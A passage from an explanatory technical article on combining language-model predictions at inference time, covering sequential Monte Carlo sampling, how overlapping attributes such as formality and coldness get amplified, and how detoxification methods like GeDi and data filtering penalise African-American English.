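Here p1 and p2 are the two models' probabilities for a text, and w1 and w2 are positive weights that add up to 1. The result has to be rescaled over all texts. The average, the product, and the whole-text versions of the ETH union and intersection all belong to this family. For positive weights, the KL theorem covers the case where τ approaches zero.

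The table shows the family applied to the enthusiastic and gloomy film models, which agree only on "fine". Each word counts as a complete text.

| τ | Name | Probability of "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum (intersection) | 0.995 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.99 |
| 0 | Product | 0.89 |
| 1 | Average | 0.40 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.32 |
| +∞ | Maximum (union) | 0.25 |

A zero probability from one model rules out a text when τ is zero or negative, as with the product, but not when τ is positive.

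### Results on practical tasks

Chan and colleagues tested pairs of prompts on three instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 14B. They used five tasks with 100 questions each and ran the method with ten particles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama.

| Task | Better single prompt | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words alphabetically | 37.1 | 37.5 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
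| Writing database queries | 36.9 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Writing structured data (JSON) | 86.1 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| School arithmetic | 73.6 | 73.4 | 78.1 | 76.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 58.3 | 49.7 | 54.5 | 57.2 |

The product beat the average in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and model, and tied in the other. It beat the better single prompt in only eight, and lost to it in seven. Three of those losses were on the multiple-choice questions. The largest was on arithmetic with Qwen, where the better prompt scored 84.8 per cent and the product 77.2. Chan and colleagues found that combining prompts helps most on questions that both prompts answer correctly some of the time. If one prompt nearly always succeeds and the other nearly always fails, the product can do worse than the good prompt alone.

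Drawing from the whole-text average is equivalent to tossing a coin to choose a prompt and letting the model write the whole answer with it. The expected accuracy is therefore the average of the two prompts' accuracies, so the combination cannot beat the better prompt except by chance or through sampling error. This provides a test of the method, and in 14 of the 15 cases the measured accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of that average. The exception was Phi-4 on arithmetic, where the two prompts scored 15.4 and 5.3 per cent and the combination scored 3.9 per cent instead of about 10. This discrepancy makes the product's 33.1 per cent on the same task weak evidence for the method.

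These comparisons don't separate the effect of the formula from that of the sampling method, but Phi-4's results on word sorting do. The better prompt alone scored 26.2 per cent. The product scored the same when sampled token by token, and improved on it, at 28.5 per cent, only when sampled with ten particles.

As particles were added, the accuracy of the product and the minimum tended to rise at first and then level off at about ten particles, while that of the average and the maximum barely changed. When the researchers turned off resampling and kept only the weights, accuracy changed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

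These tests used only positive weights, so they do not show how much whole-text sampling would improve formulas with subtraction, such as 2 M_positive − M. Subtraction may need many more particles, because the discarded sum, which never exceeds 1 in a product, then has no upper limit. For example, a token with a probability of 0.1 under the prompt and 0.0001 under the plain model adds 0.1² / 0.0001 = 100 to the sum. One particle that reached such a position could suddenly outweigh all the others.

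### Multiplying a model by a set of rules

Loula and colleagues used the same method to combine a language model with rules instead of a second model. For example, a grammar checker for database queries scores a partial query 1 if it can still become valid and 0 if it cannot. The usual approach blocks every token that would break the grammar and rescales the probabilities of the rest, which causes the same error as token-by-token multiplication.

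Llama 3.1 8B wrote correct database queries 53.1 per cent of the time on its own and 55.9 per cent with the grammar enforced token by token. Weighting ten complete queries by the discarded sums raised the rate to 59.7 per cent. On a planning task, where the model had to state a goal in a formal language, the weights made no significant difference. Loula and colleagues call the gains from this correction modest and suggest that the error may be less severe for code than for ordinary language.

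Other parts of their system had larger effects. The system also ran slower checks on unfinished texts, such as executing a partial program to look for errors. When the model had to write the formulas of drug-like molecules, adding such a check to the grammar and the weights raised the score from 0.23 to 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. Resampling raised it further, to 0.58. Resampling probably helped more here than in the tests with pairs of prompts because a check can show early that a partial text has failed, so the software can replace it.

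The number of particles needed also depended on the task. Going from 5 to 50 particles raised accuracy on the planning task from 32 to 61 per cent but barely changed it on database queries.

### What it costs

Chan and colleagues measured the average time per question on the JSON task, in seconds.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Two prompts, token by token | 1.93 | 2.19 |
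| 10 particles | 4.62 | 4.86 |
| 25 particles | 8.62 | 9.14 |
| 75 particles | 19.54 | 26.24 |

Ten particles took only about twice as long as ordinary token-by-token combination because the hardware can process them in parallel. But ordinary combination took six to eight times as long as a single prompt, although two runs per token should only double the time. Much of the additional slowdown is probably overhead in the research software.

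Working in bytes is much slower, because each token consists of several bytes and every byte requires its own step. With ten particles, it took 76 to 155 seconds per question, which is impractical for a chatbot but may be acceptable for a small experiment.

### Ten particles may be far too few

Sequential Monte Carlo is exact with unlimited particles, but it can be far from exact with the number that people can run in practice. Chan and colleagues point out that, without resampling, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the distribution that proposes the tokens.

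*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reports a clear case of this. It examines methods that raise a single model's whole-text probabilities to the fourth power to improve its reasoning. One of these, *Power-SMC* (2026), uses sequential Monte Carlo. With 64 particles, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end the particles shared only six distinct beginnings. A simpler method that periodically kept and copied the most probable partial texts achieved most of the same gains.

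Talwar and colleagues also trained a model to match the fourth-power distribution directly. It came much closer to the target than the particles did, but its accuracy gains were inconsistent across models and tasks. A fourth power is a more extreme target than an equally weighted product of two prompts, so the particles in Chan and colleagues' tests probably came closer to their target. Still, a better approximation improves the text only if the target is good.

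### An exact sample from the wrong formula

Whole-text sampling corrects the error from rescaling at each token, but the result still favours famous people more than the request requires. Even the exact product of the probabilities under the physicist and author prompts counts a name's general popularity twice, once under each prompt.

The same applies to attributes that occur together. Suppose a model can write only three replies. Applying the formula 2 M_formal − M to whole texts gives the following probabilities.

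| Reply | Plain model | Formal prompt | 2 M_formal − M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and cold | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Formal and warm | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Informal and warm | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The share of cold replies rises from 20 to 57 per cent, although the user asked only for formality. These are whole-text probabilities, so the rescaling error does not cause the rise. The share rises because formality and coldness overlap. The formal prompt doubles the probability of the cold reply, and the formula doubles it again before rescaling. More particles would only bring the output closer to 57 per cent. Unless the two attributes were independent, avoiding the change would require a different formula.

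Varying the number of particles can therefore help identify the cause of an unwanted change. If the change shrinks as the number grows, token-by-token sampling was at least partly responsible. If the change levels off at some size, the formula is the more likely cause.

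## Formal but also cold: why overlapping properties are amplified

In the last example, making the text more formal also made it colder. The same can happen with any two attributes that overlap, meaning that they tend to occur together or to exclude each other. Basic probability theory explains when adding predictions gives the right answer, how fast an overlapping trait grows with the strength, and when the growth stops.

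### When adding two attributes is correct

Suppose we want the next token x of a text that has two attributes, a and b. With ∝ meaning "proportional to", Bayes' rule gives:

P(x | a, b) ∝ P(x) × P(a, b | x)

If a and b are independent given x, the last factor splits into P(a | x) × P(b | x). Bayes' rule also says that P(a | x) is proportional to P(x | a) / P(x), and the same holds for b. Substituting both gives:

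P(x | a, b) ∝ P(x | a) × P(x | b) / P(x)

In the ETH notation this is M_a + M_b − M. The formula is exact if the two attributes are independent given x. Otherwise it is wrong by the factor P(a, b | x) / (P(a | x) × P(b | x)), unless that factor is the same for every token.

Independence given x means that once we know the next token, learning that the finished text has attribute a doesn't change the probability that it has b. This is probably close to true for positive sentiment and British spelling, but it is false for formality and coldness if formal texts are usually colder.

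The error is easiest to see when b duplicates a. In the film example, suppose that 30 per cent of all continuations of "The film was" are positive, and that the share is 75 per cent for those starting with "wonderful", 24 per cent for "fine" and 10 per cent for "awful". By Bayes' rule, the three words then have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in positive texts, the same as the prompted model's earlier predictions.

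Adding a prompt for cheerful text should change nothing if "cheerful" means exactly the same as "positive". But M_positive + M_cheerful − M then equals 2 M_positive − M, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Because the formula counts the same evidence twice, it squares the chance of a positive text, from 0.75 to 0.56 for "wonderful" and from 0.10 to 0.01 for "awful".

Without the subtraction, M_positive + M_cheerful has a total weight of 2, and dividing by this total gives back M_positive. Duplicates still matter when the formula also includes a different attribute. In M_positive + M_cheerful + M_brief, positive sentiment receives two thirds of the weight and brevity one third, although the user may have wanted them to count equally.

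Image generators combine predictions in a similar way and have the same problem. According to *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025), adding the differences works if each attribute affects a separate part of the output. A hat and a background can meet this condition in a picture, but formality and coldness usually cannot in a text, because the same words express both. *CoInD* (2025) traces the failure to training data in which two attributes usually occur together, so that a model of one partly learns the other.

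### The covariance rule

Double counting concerns formulas with two attributes, but a single attribute can also bring others with it. Let g(x) be the log-ratio that the formula adds, such as log P(x | formal) − log P(x). At strength λ, the steered distribution is:

P_λ(x) = P(x) × exp(λ × g(x)) / D, where D = Σ P(x) × exp(λ × g(x))

Let h(x) be a score for any trait, for example 1 for a cold reply and 0 for a warm one. The average of h under the steered distribution changes with λ at this rate:

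rate of change = average of (h × g) − (average of h) × (average of g)

The right-hand side is the covariance of h and g, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The proof needs only the rule for differentiating a fraction. The average of h is N / D, where N = Σ h(x) × P(x) × exp(λ × g(x)) and D is the same sum without h(x). The derivative of N / D with respect to λ is N′/D − (N/D) × (D′/D). Differentiating the exponential multiplies each term by g(x), so N′/D is the average of h × g and D′/D is the average of g. The statistics paper *Bridge-Anchored Partial Identification of a Target Mean under Outcome-Model Drift* (2026) proves a more general form of this covariance formula.

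For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the rule becomes simpler still. If p is the current share of replies with the trait, then:

rate of change = p × (1 − p) × (average g with the trait − average g without it)

A trait becomes more common if the prompt boosts replies that have it more, on average, than replies that lack it. This can happen even when the prompt doesn't mention the trait.

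The rule is exact for a single choice from a fixed list, whether of next tokens or complete replies. When the software samples token by token, the rule is exact at each step, but the effect on a complete text also depends on how early tokens change later predictions.

When the software divides a formula by its total weight, the g for raising one term's weight is 1/(total weight) times that term's log-probabilities minus those of the current combination. Raising the weight can therefore change a trait through what the term adds or by diluting the other terms.

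### Four replies

In this example, a model can write only four replies. The rows for strength 0 and strength 1 give the probabilities of these replies under the plain model and under a prompt for formality. The other rows apply the formula to whole replies.

| Strength | Formal, cold | Formal, warm | Informal, cold | Informal, warm | All formal | All cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
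| 0 (plain) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 (prompted) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.21 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | 0.79 |

The share of cold replies rises from 30 per cent to 55 per cent with the prompt and to 67 per cent at a strength of 2. The rise to 55 per cent reflects what the model has learned about formal replies. The formula produces the further rise to 67 per cent, a higher share than the model predicts under either prompt. Steering away from formality lowers the share to 13 per cent.

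Under the plain model, g averages 0.35 for cold replies and −0.81 for warm ones, a difference of 1.16. By the covariance rule, the share of cold replies initially rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.16 = 0.24 per unit of strength. At a strength of 2, the rate has dropped to 0.07.

The share of cold replies rises here for two reasons. In the plain model, 60 per cent of formal replies are cold, compared with 20 per cent of informal ones, so making more replies formal makes more of them cold. The prompt also makes formal replies more likely to be cold, because it triples the probability of the cold formal reply but multiplies that of the warm one by only 2.5. If the prompt had changed only the share of formal replies, the share of cold replies would have reached 57 per cent at a strength of 2 and could never have exceeded 60 per cent.

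As the user raises the strength, a trait that is merely common among formal texts stops growing once nearly all replies are formal, but a trait that the prompt itself favours can keep growing.

### When the effect levels off or reverses

Under this rule, the trait's growth rate approaches zero when nearly all or nearly none of the replies have the trait, because the factor p × (1 − p) approaches zero. The rate is also zero when replies with and without the trait have the same average log-ratio.

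The sign can reverse because the rule uses averages under the current steered distribution, which changes with the strength. Suppose a different prompt asks for formal and courteous replies and gives the four replies probabilities of 0.39, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.21. This prompt multiplies the probability of the formal, warm reply by 3 and that of the formal, cold reply by 2.6.

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
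|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cold replies | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

At low strengths, steering mainly replaces informal replies with formal ones, which are colder on average. At high strengths, almost all replies are already formal, so the small preference for the warm formal reply makes coldness fall. Someone who tested this prompt only at strengths of 0 and 1 would wrongly expect coldness to keep rising.

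As the strength increases, the probability of a token or reply rises as long as its log-ratio is above the current average. That average never falls, because its rate of change is the variance of g, as *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) shows for language models. The average therefore passes the log-ratio of one token after another, and only the tokens with the highest log-ratio keep gaining probability. In the table of four replies, the probability of the formal, warm reply peaks at 0.30 just below a strength of 2 and then falls.

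In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved that the same pattern occurs in activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state instead of combining predictions. Their proof uses a simplified model in which the two methods have the same mathematical form. As steering strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and falls, and tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those within it. The probability of the target concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. They then steered eleven real language models towards concepts such as joy and depression, and mostly found the same shapes. At high strengths, punctuation sometimes dominated the output and the text degenerated.

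The result that other tokens fade first depends on the simplified model's assumption that each token belongs to exactly one concept. This assumption rules out words that make a reply both formal and cold.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that when the steering strength is near zero, steering worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text in proportion to the square of the strength. But traits change in direct proportion to the strength. A little steering can therefore shift an unwanted trait noticeably while the model predicts ordinary text almost as well as before, so a check of general performance could easily miss the shift.

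### Disclaimers about chicken soup

In the chicken soup replies from Dekoninck and colleagues, the model declined to describe the taste once they subtracted the prompt for simplicity. This may be such a side effect. The subtracted prompt asked for "very simple and short language", as if the user were five years old.

It combines short answers, easy words and the way people talk to small children. Its opposite therefore includes long words, but also the stiff tone of an official notice, as in "As a text-based AI model, I cannot experience the taste."

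The same two formulas produced no disclaimers when the researchers asked how to finish a boring task faster. One reply began by greeting the reader as a "fellow sentient being". The factor p × (1 − p) may explain the difference. A chatbot has some reason to mention that it has no senses when asked about taste, so the disclaimer already has some probability to amplify, but it has almost no reason to mention this when asked about boring tasks.

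This evidence is anecdotal because there is just one reply for each formula and question. The subtraction is also not the only possible cause of the disclaimer. The lower total weight strengthened the other terms, which in one of the two formulas included a prompt for formal language. That prompt could have produced the disclaimer by itself.

### Palette of Language Models

Yang and colleagues designed their formula to deal with overlap. Their example combines a model that responds formally with one that responds in a child's tone. A child's tone is also informal, so adding the two partly cancels the formality the user asked for. They argue that linear formulas, their name for the weighted sums in the ETH framework, don't account for this.

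Their solution changes each attribute's weight from token to token. They start with the probability that the combined model picks a token, given whether each attribute's model picks it. They then minimise the conditional mutual information of each pair of attributes, a measure of how much one still helps predict the other once the final token is known. The resulting formula multiplies each attribute's log-probability for a token by 1 + 1/p, where p is the probability that the attribute's model gives that token.

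This weight grows without limit for rare tokens, so Yang and colleagues replaced it with 2 + e^(−p) in their experiments. The new weight ranges from 3 for a very unlikely token to about 2.37 for one with probability 1. They add the plain model's log-probability and divide the sum by a constant. The formula also has a small term for tokens that an attribute's model does not pick, but varying that term's weight made no consistent difference.

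The weight for each attribute depends only on that attribute's own prediction. An intermediate step of the derivation contains quantities from the other attributes, but a later simplification removes them, so the final formula does not account for overlap. If a user enters the same prompt twice, each copy gets the same weight it would get alongside an unrelated prompt.

The formula penalises unlikely tokens more heavily, much as a lower temperature does. Without the plain model's term, it would turn the positive prompt's probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 into 0.53, 0.40 and 0.07. A token with a probability of 0.001 would lose about four fifths of it.

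The derivation also assumes that the attributes' predictions are independent, on the grounds that the models are "separate neural networks". In the experiments, they were one network under different prompts. Even separate networks would not rule out double counting. Two models that draw their next tokens separately do so independently even if their predictions are identical, but double counting depends on whether the attributes are independent given the text.

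#### The test with a hidden conflict

To test their formula, Yang and colleagues had Llama-2-7b continue film reviews under two prompts. One asked for a very positive sentiment. The other asked for non-toxic text with "a slight negative sentiment", which deliberately conflicted with the first. They gave the second prompt between 0.1 and 1.0 times the strength of the first and averaged the results over ten settings.

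| Formula | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.533 | 15.51 |
| Union | 0.442 | 13.90 |
| Palette | 0.556 | 6.56 |

Palette scored 2.3 percentage points higher than the linear formula. In the reverse test, where the goal was negative sentiment, it led by 1.3 points. Its perplexity was less than half the linear formula's in both tests, as expected from a formula that suppresses unlikely tokens. Running the linear formula at a lower temperature would show how much of the improvement comes from that suppression alone.

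Yang and colleagues also reversed the hidden instruction, so that both prompts pushed the sentiment in the same direction. A formula that corrects for overlap should then gain less than one that counts the sentiment twice. The linear formula's score rose by 0.58 points for positive sentiment and 0.69 points for negative sentiment, while Palette's rose by 0.19 points for each.

These differences are small and noisy. Across the ten settings for positive sentiment, the linear formula's change ranged from −0.76 to 1.24 points and Palette's from −0.67 to 1.18. If we treat the settings as independent measurements, the gap between the formulas is about two standard errors for positive sentiment and one and a half for negative. Palette could also have gained less because it started from a higher score and had less room to improve.

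The second test casts doubt on the first, because reversing the hidden instruction changed the linear formula's score by less than 0.7 points. The conflict can therefore have lowered that score only slightly, and most of Palette's 2.3-point lead must have another cause.

The results at different strengths also suggest that Palette did not resolve the conflict, because its lead shrank as the conflicting prompt became stronger, when it should have grown. Palette led by 2.2 points when that prompt had a tenth of the other's strength and by 1.0 point when the two were equal. When Yang and colleagues added a third prompt, for a child's tone with some negative sentiment, the lead again shrank as the conflicting prompts became stronger, from 3.1 to 1.7 points.

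The test also lacks a prompt-only result. A single prompt asking for a positive, non-toxic review might have avoided the conflict with a fraction of the computation.

### Penalties based on measured correlations

Two of Palette's developers later worked on *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which does use information about overlap. It first combines the predictions of several fine-tuned Llama 2 models with the usual weighted sum. Another copy of Llama 2 then rewrites the text in several rounds, guided by classifiers for 17 attributes.

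Each rewrite targets a few attributes and is penalized for changing any others. The penalty depends on the correlation between attributes, which Li and colleagues measured by running their classifiers on a large collection of texts. When the system raises romance, for example, it penalizes changes in love more than changes in unrelated attributes, because love and romance are strongly correlated. The system keeps a rewrite only if it improves the total score.

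Li and colleagues compared C3TG with model arithmetic and a single rewriting prompt on five-sentence stories, but did not include Palette. They tested overlapping attributes by asking for both romance and love, and conflicting attributes by asking for both fear and joy. Error is the average distance from the requested scores, and drift is the average change in all the attributes they did not intend to change. Lower is better for both.

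| Method | Overlap: error | Overlap: drift | Conflict: error | Conflict: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Prompt only | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| C3TG | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Li and colleagues conclude that model arithmetic "amplifies positively correlated attributes". Their numbers are consistent with this but do not establish it, because drift counts increases and decreases alike. With overlapping attributes, model arithmetic drifted only slightly more than the prompt did, so prompting evidently causes side effects too.

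The comparison may also be unfair to model arithmetic. In the paper's sample stories, model arithmetic produces broken English, such as "Sam want happy trip USA", whereas the samples from ETH are mostly fluent. The strengths may have been too high, and garbled text could raise the drift scores by itself. C3TG rewrites each story until the story passes C3TG's own classifiers, which probably helps in a test scored by classifiers.

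An experiment with parts of C3TG switched off gives better evidence that the penalty is useful. Without the penalty, the share of correctly matched attributes fell from 90 to 78 per cent on the same collection of stories. But C3TG is more complicated than a formula, because it needs trained models, 17 classifiers and about three rounds of rewriting, with an average of four attempts in each.

### Subtracting the unwanted trait

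A simpler correction is to change what the formula subtracts. 2 M_formal − M contrasts formal replies with ordinary ones, which are warmer, so the contrast includes coldness. If the formula instead subtracts the model prompted to give cold replies, both sides are cold and much of the unwanted difference cancels.

Suppose a prompt for coldness gives the four replies, in the same order as before, probabilities of 0.35, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.25.

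| Formula | All formal | All cold |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| M_formal | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 2 M_formal − M | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| 2 M_formal − M_cold | 0.91 | 0.30 |

The last formula returns coldness to its original level and gives up only a little formality. The match is this close because of the chosen numbers. In general, the user has to tune the weight of the cold prompt, starting from the covariance rule. For a small step, coldness stays constant if its covariance with the formal log-ratio equals the weight times its covariance with the cold log-ratio. The user can estimate both covariances by sampling replies and scoring them for coldness.

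The DExperts sentiment test used the same principle to cancel its two small models' shared bias towards films. *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (2023) applies the idea to systems that sometimes translate into the wrong language, by running one model on contrasting inputs. The paper compares its method for reducing wrong-language output to negative prompting in image generation.

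The correction works only for traits the user already knows about and can describe in a prompt. Subtracting a prompt also has side effects. If cold replies tend to be short, subtracting the cold prompt will make replies longer. If coldness and formality overlap very strongly, removing one will remove most of the other.

A user can avoid some of this by contrasting matched prompts, such as "formal and friendly" with "informal and friendly", so that both request the same warmth. Using several such pairs should help further, because their accidental differences will tend to cancel. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) finds that, when reading a model's internal state, a contrast between two items rarely isolates a single concept, and that averaging over several baselines cancels the unintended ones. In model arithmetic, though, each additional prompt requires another run of the model for every token.

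The union operator solves a different problem, and it still suppresses harmless words that tend to occur in toxic text, such as words from a dialect. Sampling whole texts does not help either, because overlapping properties are already amplified in the table of four replies, which is based on sampling whole texts.

Other researchers try to remove the overlap during training. *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (2024) adds artificial counterexamples to offset unbalanced correlations between attributes such as topic and sentiment. This requires training a model, which model arithmetic with prompts was meant to avoid. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes controlling one attribute without affecting others as an ongoing challenge and gives spurious correlations as the cause.

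Lowering the strength is the easiest remedy, but it reduces the wanted attribute too. In the example with the formal prompt, lowering the strength from 2 to 1 cuts the share of cold replies from 67 to 55 per cent and that of formal ones from 94 to 70 per cent. A strength of 1 is the same as using the prompt alone, so prompting alone does not remove the overlap. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found the same in real models. Instructions to emphasise one value also increased the emphasis on others, slightly more often than activation steering with a correction for overlap did.

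## Detoxified models and African-American English: a correlated property suppressed

The coldness in the table of four replies came from invented numbers, but researchers have measured the same kind of overlap between toxicity and dialect in real models. African-American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar and, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), more than 30 million speakers. Several methods that made GPT-2 less toxic also made it worse at this dialect, and stronger steering did more damage.

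### GeDi: a small model as the judge

One of these methods was GeDi, which also appeared in the DExperts toxicity test. To build it, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) trained a 345-million-parameter language model on toxic and non-toxic comments, each preceded by a code for its label. The model can therefore predict the next token for either kind of text.

At each step, the software runs this small model once with each code. For every candidate token x, Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into the probability that the text so far plus x is non-toxic:

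C(x) = P(text with x | non-toxic) / [P(text with x | non-toxic) + P(text with x | toxic)]

The software multiplies this judgement into the large model's prediction, with ω as the strength, and rescales:

P(x) × C(x)^ω

GeDi scores the whole vocabulary with two runs of the small model, whereas a classifier such as FUDGE's has to score each candidate separately. GPT-2 XL took 0.095 seconds per token with GeDi, 0.060 on its own and 3.1 with PPLM.

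In the film example, the small models of positive and negative reviews give "wonderful", "fine" and "awful" C values of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.29. With the strength ω set to 1, the steered probabilities are about 0.32, 0.50 and 0.17. Krause and colleagues set ω to 30 for most tasks, which would make "wonderful" almost certain here. The effect is milder later in a text because they average the small models' evidence over all the tokens so far, so each new token counts for less.

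Human raters scored toxicity from 1 to 3, and GeDi lowered GPT-2 XL's average from 1.45 to 1.17 without loss of quality. But an early version sometimes stopped in mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues suggest that the small model could not confidently classify a text as non-toxic until it had ended, so the formula made ending it more likely. They fixed this by giving the non-toxic class a higher starting probability.

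### GPT-2 on matched tweets

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied GeDi to GPT-2 Medium, with the smallest GPT-2 as the judge. They also tested three other methods:

- DAPT trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic comments.
- PPLM, also part of the DExperts test, adjusts GPT-2's internal state while it writes.
- Filtering generates ten texts and returns the one that a classifier rates least toxic.

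All four learned from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that human annotators had labelled for toxicity. Xu and colleagues left out disputed comments, those that 10 to 50 per cent of annotators had labelled toxic.

For the evaluation, they used tweets in African-American English and versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, their term for the variety more typical of white Americans. They also collected 1,000 tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perspective API had rated all of these tweets as non-toxic.

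Dekoninck and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well the plain model predicted steered text. Xu and colleagues instead measured how well the steered model predicted text people had written. A high perplexity here means the steered model would rarely write such text itself.

With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on the tweets with identity mentions. The move from comments to tweets probably caused part of the rise, but it affects both sets.

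The researchers then varied ω in GeDi. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. Under strong steering, it was almost 400 times as high, meaning that a typical token in the African-American English tweets had about 1/400 of the probability of a typical token in the matched versions.

This does not mean the model's own writing became 400 times worse, because a few tokens with probabilities near zero can raise perplexity enormously. At GeDi's default strength of 30, the perplexities were nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used 0.3 for their main comparison.

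A test with crowdworkers shows the practical effect better. The models continued the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and the workers compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity but usually lowered the quality of the text, more so after African-American English prompts. The largest drop was in staying on topic, where workers preferred GeDi's continuation half as often after African-American English prompts as after White-aligned ones.

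Crowdworkers unfamiliar with a dialect may judge it unfairly. But this bias would probably count against plain GPT-2, whose continuations were more likely to stay in the dialect, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

### How dialect got into the toxicity label

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels, because annotators often didn't know African-American English and mistook harmless sentences for toxic ones. The sample of comments was also biased. People direct much of their abuse at minorities, so words for these groups occur unusually often in toxic comments.

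*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises evidence of racial bias in hate-speech classifiers and in annotators' ratings. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African-American English. Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. In a later study by Sap's group, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

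A modest bias in the labels can become a large one in the text. Suppose that 2 per cent of comments are in African-American English, and that annotators label 20 per cent of these toxic but 10 per cent of the rest. The dialect then makes up 3.9 per cent of the toxic comments and 1.8 per cent of the non-toxic ones, a ratio of 2.2. If GeDi's small model learns this ratio and nothing else, C is 0.31 for a harmless dialect word and 0.51 for its standard equivalent.

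| Strength ω | Relative probability that the dialect word keeps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.8% |

The dialect word loses probability even though it is harmless. The covariance rule predicts this for any trait that the steering signal scores lower on average. Each unit of steering strength multiplies this loss, which helps explain why the perplexity ratio grew so fast.

Contrasting two sets of texts does not remove this bias, because the contrast cancels only what both sets share, and the toxic and non-toxic sets contain different amounts of dialect. In the DExperts sentiment test, film words cancelled because both sets contained them. GeDi cancelled film words too. When its small model wrote alone, 61 per cent of the positive book continuations looked like film reviews, but only 2 per cent did when the model guided GPT-2 XL.

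DExperts has the same weakness. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, found that DExperts reduced toxicity more than the other methods they compared, but made GPT-2's portrayal of demographic groups more unequal. They propose a method that reduces both problems by adjusting some of the model's parameters while it generates text.

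### What DeepMind confirmed

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) studied a 1.4-billion-parameter model at DeepMind. They used PPLM and output filtering, but measured the effects on dialect and identity mainly in models trained on filtered web text. The strictest filter kept only the 22 per cent of documents with the lowest toxicity scores from Perspective API.

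They measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English than on White-aligned ones (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. Filtering also created new gaps. The unfiltered model predicted texts about female and male actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the texts about women. Texts about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it.

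These models used no formula, so the results support the explanation that the bias comes from the toxicity scores rather than from a particular way of applying them.

A bias can also have little effect on the loss. If a filter on finished texts lets through only one in a hundred texts about some group, the loss on a 100-token text about that group rises by at most 0.046 per token. Welbl and colleagues therefore warn that a small gap in loss does not prove equal treatment.

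After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective API still scored as very likely toxic were harmless according to human raters. Of the strictest model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30 per cent contained the word "gay". Steering further against such a score would mainly remove harmless mentions.

The other disagreement concerns dialect. The table shows the results when the models continued tweets.

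| Model | Dialect of the prompt | Automatic: chance of a toxic text in 25 | Human: average toxicity, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | African-American | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Unfiltered | White-aligned | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter | African-American | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Strictest filter | White-aligned | 0.14 | 0.04 |

The automatic scores were higher after prompts in African-American English for both models, while the human scores were about the same for both dialects. But the human scores come from only 100 texts per row and have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could easily fail to show a true difference of the same relative size as the automatic one.

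Unlike Xu and colleagues, Welbl and colleagues also found almost no change in how grammatical, comprehensible or consistent the text was. But they did not report these ratings separately for each dialect, so the average could hide a loss in one dialect.

### Do prompts carry the same bias?

PREADD, self-debiasing and the union formula use a prompt that describes toxic text to steer away from it, and need no labelled comments. Xu and colleagues predicted that steering with prompts would probably show the same type of bias, but did not test this.

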